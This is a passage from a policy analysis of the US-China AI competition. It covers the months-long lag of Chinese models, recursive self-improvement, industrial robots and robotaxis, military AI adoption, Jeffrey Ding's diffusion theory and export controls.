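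Citing GLM-5.3, the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China wrote in their report of 20 November that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity. Their main evidence on this point is Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic benefits from fear of Chinese models without safeguards. CAISI made the narrower claim that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, which does not by itself show that it matches Mythos Preview.

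A week after the committees reported, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of chip controls and the crackdown on distillation. Z.AI had just missed its release date for GLM-5.5, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had launched Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

Those three models are too new for the comparisons above. The latest Chinese model in NIST's list of evaluations is GLM-5.3, so CAISI has not yet published a test comparing a Chinese model with those three. The case for a wider gap in December therefore depends on a delay, a forecast and new American releases, and one strong Chinese model could overturn it.

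### Why a few months might be decisive

The value of a lead of some months depends largely on recursive self-improvement, which Rhodium Group describes as a spectrum. AI companies have used AI for years to write code and run chips more efficiently. At the far end of the spectrum, which Rhodium thinks may be approaching, models would build their successors without human help. Anthropic expects that stage to be decisive, but Jensen Huang does not.

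If automated research made progress ten times as fast, and China reached the same stage seven months after the United States, the American lead would still be seven months. But in that time the United States would have made 70 months' worth of progress at today's speed, or nearly six years. That progress would be about 82 points on Epoch's index, almost three times the gain from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025.

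If the follower could progress at the same rate, it would still reach the same capabilities seven months later. The lead would be decisive only if the leader did something irreversible in those seven months or could keep widening the gap. One such irreversible act would be disabling a rival's data centres by hacking. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes in its American sabotage scenarios that governments would consider this.

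The United States could plausibly pull further ahead if AI systems do the research, because they need chips both to think and to run experiments. A country with a sixth of its competitor's computing power could run perhaps a sixth as many of these AI researchers. Chinese developers would also lose their best shortcut, because they cannot distil a model that an American company keeps for internal use. Together, these effects are the strongest reason to think that China's lag, which has so far stayed at about seven months, might grow.

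### Why it might not be

The tenfold speed-up is an assumption. Thousands of automated researchers could produce ideas faster than anyone could test them, and a training run that needs three months on 40,000 chips would still take three months if an AI designed it. If experiments are the bottleneck, automating the researchers would speed up progress by much less than tenfold.

Spies could also erase the lead quickly by stealing a frontier model's parameters. Mahmood told Congress that insiders believe foreign states regularly do this. His source is a think-tank report that relies on unnamed people, so the claim is hard to assess. But if an American company automated its research, its model parameters would be far more valuable than they are now.

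Even a large lead in a powerful technology does not always give a country control. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949, but it did not use those four years to stop the Soviet programme. An AI lead might be easier to exploit, since hacking kills fewer people than bombing, but a government would still have to decide to use it.

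Other sceptics think the race to the frontier matters less than what people do with the technology. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that organisations adopt AI only as fast as they can change how they work. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but by 1920 electric motors supplied only about half of the mechanical power in American factories, because owners had to rebuild their factories around them. If AI spreads that slowly, a seven-month lead at the frontier will make little difference in the long run.

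Beijing seems to be betting that putting AI to use matters more than leading at the frontier. Kyle Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to apply AI rather than reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly anything a human can. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, argues that publishing models openly helps Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier with few chips, because many users improve and adapt the models. By March, developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. However, China cannot get enough chips, which gives its government good reason to say the frontier is unimportant, and Chinese companies are still trying to reach it.

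The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) objects to both camps' interest in who is ahead and argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do rather than how far they trail. A model can be used to cause harm even when better US models exist. In late September and early October, somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House committees cite the case as a warning.

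A lead can still help if defenders use it. Fasano and colleagues write that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software while models like Mythos Preview were scarce. Anthropic's figure is for vulnerabilities found, not fixed, but these discoveries are the clearest example so far of a benefit from a few months' lead.

### What would settle the argument

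Progress nearly doubled in speed in 2024, but Chinese developers did not fall further behind. Kimi K2 Thinking's lag in late 2025 was almost exactly the average since 2023. This is partial evidence that followers can keep up when progress accelerates. However, the speed-up came with reasoning models, and DeepSeek worked out how to build one and published its method within months. Followers might find it harder to catch up with a company that automated its own research, because that company would have strong reasons to keep its method secret.

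The United States would appear to have a decisive lead if China's lag grew in months while the ratio of American to Chinese computing power stayed the same. It would also help to know whether American laboratories are making more progress with the same number of chips, and whether the gap between their internal models and the ones they sell is growing. Outsiders cannot see either of these. Government testers could, but the framework under Executive Order 14409 concentrates on models close to release.

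Huang's view will look better if Chinese developers keep matching new American models after four to eight months, even as AI takes over more of the research in American laboratories. It will also look better if companies find that adding more AI researchers mostly lengthens the queue for chips.

One way to measure the lag is to see when a Chinese model matches GPT-6.2 Astra. A match by the middle of 2027 would be on the usual schedule. If no Chinese model has matched it by early 2028, the lag will be longer than any that Epoch recorded between 2023 and 2025. The November rule on renting chips could still be the cause of a longer lag, and separating its effect from that of self-improvement would require knowing how many chips Chinese developers actually had.

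## China's progress in applied and networked AI

China's government has focused its AI plans mainly on use, whereas the lag between American and Chinese models measures only what AI can do. The government wants AI in factories, cars, hospitals and government offices, and wants the machines there to share data and act together, which is known as networked AI. Chinese factories now install nine times as many industrial robots a year as American factories do, but a Chinese lead is doubtful or absent in driverless taxis and in ordinary businesses' use of AI.

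### What Beijing has planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan called for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some kinds of AI by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target of 1 trillion yuan a year for the core AI industry by 2030. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) puts the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $170 billion, in 2025. If that figure is right, the industry met its target five years early, but the government, which set the target, also decides which companies count as core.

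The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, treats the AI Plus programme of August 2025 as a continuation of the same strategy. Under the programme, the State Council (2025) told every ministry and province to bring AI into six fields: science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. It also set targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 for the penetration rate of AI agents and "new generation smart terminal devices", such as connected cars, AI phones and robots.

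The State Council did not explain what the rate measures. It could be the share of people who own such a device, of companies that use one, or of new devices sold. MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, regards the numbers as aspirations that show officials and companies where to focus. Ministries and provinces then write more detailed plans. The manufacturing plan, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, provides for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises" that others can copy.

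Some of the programme's smaller instructions are easier to check. The State Council ordered the construction of national pilot bases, where companies can try AI before paying to install it, and officials have set up more than 30. It also encouraged universities to give course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

### Does Beijing want human-level AI?

Kyle Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology for industry, not artificial general intelligence (AGI). These documents are consistent with his testimony, as AI Plus has targets for devices and agents but none for human-level AI. The spending is too. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Robots and other "embodied AI" are a main target of a new $138 billion state venture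 fund.

Chan concedes that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. DeepSeek's founder has called it the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a first step towards superintelligence. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo also called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but people on both sides of this argument can cite that statement because the phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI".

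Chan is probably right about the government's present priorities, but those priorities are weak evidence of what it would do with more chips. Beijing also doesn't have to choose between applied and frontier AI yet, because a data centre that serves factories now can train a frontier model later, and the companies that want AGI are already building models that the government wants factories to use.

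### How many businesses use AI?

China's planning agency said in December 2026 that AI penetration in key industries was over 80% (Xinhua, *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application*, 2026). A state research centre found a much lower figure for manufacturers, which used AI in 34.2% of key applications in the first half of 2026, up 5.5 points from a year earlier (马 and 汪, *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*, 2026). Both figures could be correct if the planning agency counts every industry in which some companies use AI, but in that case the 80% is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

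China's industry ministry says that over 30% of larger manufacturers use AI, according to Yicai's *上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) gives the results for all businesses with employees, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averages them by company size.

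| Country | Businesses | Share using AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Larger manufacturers, any AI | Over 30% |
| China | Larger manufacturers, large models | 10.6% |
| United States | 250 or more employees | 40.7% |
| United States | 100 to 249 employees | 33.5% |
| United States | All with employees | 25.0% |

A Chinese manufacturer counts as "larger" if its annual revenue is at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million), so many of these companies have fewer than 100 employees. The American figures cover every industry, including offices where staff can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. Neither country has a clear lead on this evidence. American use is also rising quickly and stood at 17.3% of all businesses in November 2025, although the Census Bureau has since reworded its question to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI".

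Chinese consumers appear to be further ahead in adopting AI. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by June 2026, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index puts American adoption at 28%, 24th in the world, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. The two counts use different methods, so the real difference may be much smaller. About three-quarters of the Chinese users ask AI to answer questions, which is useful to them but not the industrial transformation that the State Council ordered.

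### Robots and driverless taxis

China's lead is clearest in industrial robots. Its factories installed 354,000 in 2025, or 59% of the world total, compared with almost 38,500 in American factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of China's new robots. About 2 million robots now operate in Chinese factories, according to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

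American factories still have more robots for each worker. The International Federation of Robotics counts 307 per 10,000 manufacturing employees in the United States and 166 in China. It had earlier put China at 470 and third in the world, in the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years*. China has since fallen to 22nd place without losing any robots, because the federation adopted new Chinese labour statistics that include far more workers. For 2 million robots, the two densities imply

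2,000,000 ÷ 470 × 10,000 ≈ 43 million workers

2,000,000 ÷ 166 × 10,000 ≈ 120 million workers

The larger workforce estimate is more plausible because China makes over a quarter of the world's manufactured goods. The International Federation of Robotics reports that robot density grew 17% in a year in China and 4% in North America. At those rates, China would overtake the United States in about five years.

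Most industrial robots are mechanical arms that repeat set movements, so these numbers measure automation more than AI. Humanoid robots depend more on AI because they must navigate places designed for people. Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The research firm IDC attributes 77.9% of shipments to China, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), but TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a much higher share. IDC may be counting robots bought in China rather than robots made there. By either measure, American makers such as Tesla have shipped few.

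Few humanoids do factory work yet. *2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that Counterpoint Research counted about 22,000 humanoid shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of the robots went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, and only 13% to manufacturing. That is about 2,900 factory humanoids in six months, while Chinese factories install about ten times as many ordinary robots in a single month.

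Data collection may prove the most important of these uses. A language model can learn from the web, but the web has no comparable record of how it feels to pick up an egg or plug in a cable. Local governments in China have helped set up laboratories where people steer robots through such tasks to produce training data. Chan thinks American companies such as Google DeepMind and Physical Intelligence have the best AI models for robots, but he doubts they can match Chinese production.

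American companies are ahead in driverless taxis. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has about 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026). Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) calculated that its cars gave 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

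Baidu, a leading Chinese robotaxi operator, said that it passed 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Waymo had reached that level about six months earlier, a lag close to the one for AI models. In June 2026, *Waymo Holds Robotaxi Lead As Chinese Rivals Close The Gap Globally* (Scott, 2026) reported that Waymo was still ahead but that its Chinese competitors were gaining.

### What connecting machines adds

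A machine on its own learns only from what happens to it. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a million kilometres and a taxi drives 100,000 kilometres a year, one taxi would encounter it once in ten years. A fleet of 4,000 would encounter it 400 times a year, and engineers could train the driving software on all 400 encounters if the cars send back their recordings.

The company then needs to improve the software only once and can send the new version to every car overnight, whereas human drivers each have to learn the same lesson themselves. Connected machines can also coordinate. Warehouse robots can divide up a set of orders, and a factory can slow one production line when a camera on another finds faulty parts.

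In AI Plus, the State Council called for an "intelligent Internet of Everything" that would include cars, phones, robots and household appliances. It wanted similar links throughout industry, from design to production and service. The Chinese Academy of Engineering counts more than 30,000 "basic-level" smart factories and more than 20,000 "5G plus industrial internet" projects, which use fast mobile networks to connect industrial equipment. According to 马 and 汪, nearly half of Chinese companies collaborate over networks. But a company might count as collaborating if it shares its orders with a supplier, which doesn't require AI.

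Connected machines can also fail together. When a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The staff could not keep up with so many requests at once, and some cars blocked junctions. An attacker who took over a company's update system could cause much more harm. If China connects more of its economy than the United States does, it will have more to lose from hacking, where a few months' lead in AI models has so far been most useful.

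### Chinese models in other countries

China's AI spreads abroad mostly through open-weight models. In July 2026 the industry ministry put their cumulative downloads at more than 10 billion worldwide, Yicai reported. Chan told Congress that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. Some of the users are American, including Airbnb, whose chief executive has said that its customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

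Ten billion downloads is more than one for every person in the world, which suggests that downloads are only loosely related to use. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts, while one company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it. The comparison also omits the strongest American models, because they are not available for download.

An official Chinese report also found that the top six models on a leading global ranking of AI use were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). Such rankings usually come from services that give developers access to many companies' models. They favour cheap models and omit large customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. American companies still earn far more from their models, as Chan acknowledges, and those earnings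 pay for chips.

The benefit to China of giving its models away is harder to measure. A developer in Nairobi or Jakarta who builds a product around Qwen has a reason to stay with it and to rent computing from Alibaba. But because the weights are open, the developer can also run the model on anyone's machines and easily replace it when a better one appears.

### AI in the Chinese and American armed forces

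Chinese military writers describe three stages of modernisation. Mechanisation gave armies engines and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected commanders and weapons through computer networks. In the third stage, "intelligentisation", AI helps to find targets, plan operations and steer weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as approaching, and in 2022 Xi Jinping told the party congress that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

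The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects a future war to be a contest between two networks of sensors, command posts and weapons. It plans to use AI to find the weakest point in the enemy's network and choose a way to hit it before the enemy can respond.

Drone swarms apply the same idea on a smaller scale. The drones share their positions and camera footage, and divide the targets among themselves. If the enemy shoots one down, another takes over its task. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that one soldier could control a swarm of more than 200. A televised demonstration is poor evidence of how a swarm would perform against an enemy that jams its radio links and shoots back. The PLA also has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

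Procurement records give a better idea of what the PLA is trying to buy. A Reuters investigation in October 2025 found about a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself on support missions. According to The Cipher Brief, the PLA has also used DeepSeek in modernising its hospitals. These records do not establish that the PLA has used DeepSeek in combat, because a tender only shows what a buyer wants, and a supplier may mention DeepSeek mainly because it is fashionable.

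The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) notes American forces' confirmed use of AI in operations in Venezuela and Iran. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military used Claude, through software from the data company Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In the war with Iran, according to *The Washington Post*, Palantir's Maven system used Claude to help propose and rank hundreds of targets. At the time, the Pentagon was expelling Claude's developer, Anthropic, from its supply chain.

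The United States has been slower with hardware. Under its Replicator programme, the Pentagon planned to field thousands of autonomous drones by August 2025 but fielded only hundreds. China has an advantage because its companies make most of the world's small civilian drones and many of the drone parts that other countries use.

### Does faster adoption beat a better model?

The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb a new technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to its command systems.

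This can be put as a sum:

months the AI in use trails the frontier = months the country's best model trails + months needed to field it

Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind the frontier, and American forces need 24 months to put a new model into service while the PLA needs 12. The AI that American forces use would then be 24 months behind the frontier, and the PLA's would be 19 months behind. The PLA would have the better AI in the field even though China had the weaker models. With a seven-month gap, this is true whenever the PLA fields new models more than seven months faster than American forces do.

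The history of Maven supports Estes. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage, and in 2024 first acknowledged using it to find targets for air strikes. But Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024 that they were bringing Claude to classified networks, and the raid on Caracas came only 14 months later. Building the first system takes years because it requires connecting the data, getting security approvals and changing how officers work. Replacing the model inside it is much quicker, so a lead of several months becomes more valuable once the system exists. Trump's instruction in NSPM-11 to provide the newest models "without delay" would help most with replacing models in existing systems.

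The claim also holds better for some kinds of military work than for others. An intelligence agency can use a better model for hacking on the day it gets one, so a few months' lead can matter a great deal. A drone unit depends more on how many drones it has and whether they keep working when the enemy cuts their communications. The Cipher Brief points out that most military AI needs a connection, and that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon allows access only through the cloud. The US Army's Project ARIA aims to produce AI that works without reliable communications, but it is still in early development. Chinese companies are strong in small open-weight models, which suit work with unreliable communications better than a huge model in a distant data centre.

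It is unclear whether the PLA adopts AI faster than the US military. The Cipher Brief exaggerates both China's speed and America's slowness when it says China can put its technology companies to work for the military "tomorrow" but the United States must first pass a bill. The Pentagon brought eight more AI companies onto its classified networks in May 2026 without a new law. Since 2023, Xi has removed many senior commanders, including some who had run weapons purchasing, and their successors may be wary of signing contracts for anything new.

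### Jeffrey Ding on how technology makes countries powerful

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains the most from it, whoever invented it. Many historians and officials assume instead that a country rises by dominating the newest industries. According to Ding, very few technologies change the balance of power, and those that do are general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which make many different industries more productive. They do so only after ordinary companies have adopted them, which takes decades.

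Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the late nineteenth century, and by 1914 made most of the world's synthetic dyes. But the United States had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through more of its economy, and it became the leading industrial power. In the 1980s Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. But American businesses made wider use of computers, and Japan fell behind. Ding attributes both outcomes largely to education. In each case the United States trained many ordinary engineers who could apply the technology, while its competitor concentrated on training fewer, excellent ones.

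AI Plus is consistent with Ding's work, but Ding doubts that China is good at spreading technology, and writes of its "diffusion deficit". By his measures, China ranks far higher at producing new science and technology than at getting it into general use. Its businesses were slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software, and its universities have weaker links with ordinary companies. People who judge China by its papers and patents would therefore overestimate its power.

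Some of the figures from 2026 support him. China installs more robots than the rest of the world combined, yet ranks 22nd in robots per worker, and about nine in ten of its larger manufacturers do not use large models. But China has spread some technologies quickly. Around half of the new cars sold there in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids, compared with about a tenth in the United States. Cars may be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread, though, because a factory has to reorganise its work around AI, while a driver only has to buy the car.

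Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023). Electricity changed war slowly, through communications, transport and arms production as well as new weapons. If AI follows the same course, neither a seven-month lead nor a year's advantage in fielding drones matters much. The theory would be a bad guide if self-improving AI gave one country an overwhelming advantage within a year or two, before either country's factories had adapted.

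### Do American measures reach this competition?

A robot or car runs much of its AI on a chip inside the machine, which can be far weaker than a data-centre chip. Nvidia's Orin, which many Chinese cars and robots use, can do at most 254 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

254 × 8 = 2,032 TPP

That is less than half the 4,800 at which chips need a licence for export to China. BIS sets lower thresholds only for chips designed or marketed for data centres. American controls therefore do little to stop Chinese companies from putting AI into machines.

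US export controls on chips have more effect on AI that runs in data centres. Chinese developers need restricted chips, or many more domestic ones, to train the models for robots and to serve 700 million users. AI agents, which the State Council wants in use almost everywhere by 2030, need far more computing than a chatbot because they work through many steps for each task. AI Plus may therefore leave Chinese developers with even fewer chips for research.

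The measures on frontier models affect even less of this competition, because a task such as checking parts with a camera in a Chongqing factory does not need a model as capable as Claude Mythos. Better defences against distillation may slow improvements in Chinese open-weight models, but companies can keep using the ones they have.

Other American rules deal with connected machines directly. In January 2025 BIS banned Chinese software for connected cars from the 2027 model year, and hardware from the 2030 model year. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving most new models of foreign-made drones. These rules restrict the use of Chinese machines in the United States and the data they could send to China, but they do not slow the spread of the same machines in China, Brazil or Indonesia.

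The Atlantic Council's commission ranks AI adoption equally with innovation and proposes a national scorecard to track both. Its members include executives of Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Anthropic, companies that would gain from more adoption, but Ding's theory supports the commission's ranking. Most national security measures since 2022 do not address adoption by ordinary businesses. NSPM-11 covers only the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

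China has the strongest export controls affecting robots and drones. It makes about 90% of the world's powerful rare-earth magnets, which go into the motors of robots, drones and electric cars and which a better AI model cannot replace. When Beijing began to require export licences for some of these magnets in April 2025, Elon Musk said the shortage was affecting production of Tesla's humanoid robot.
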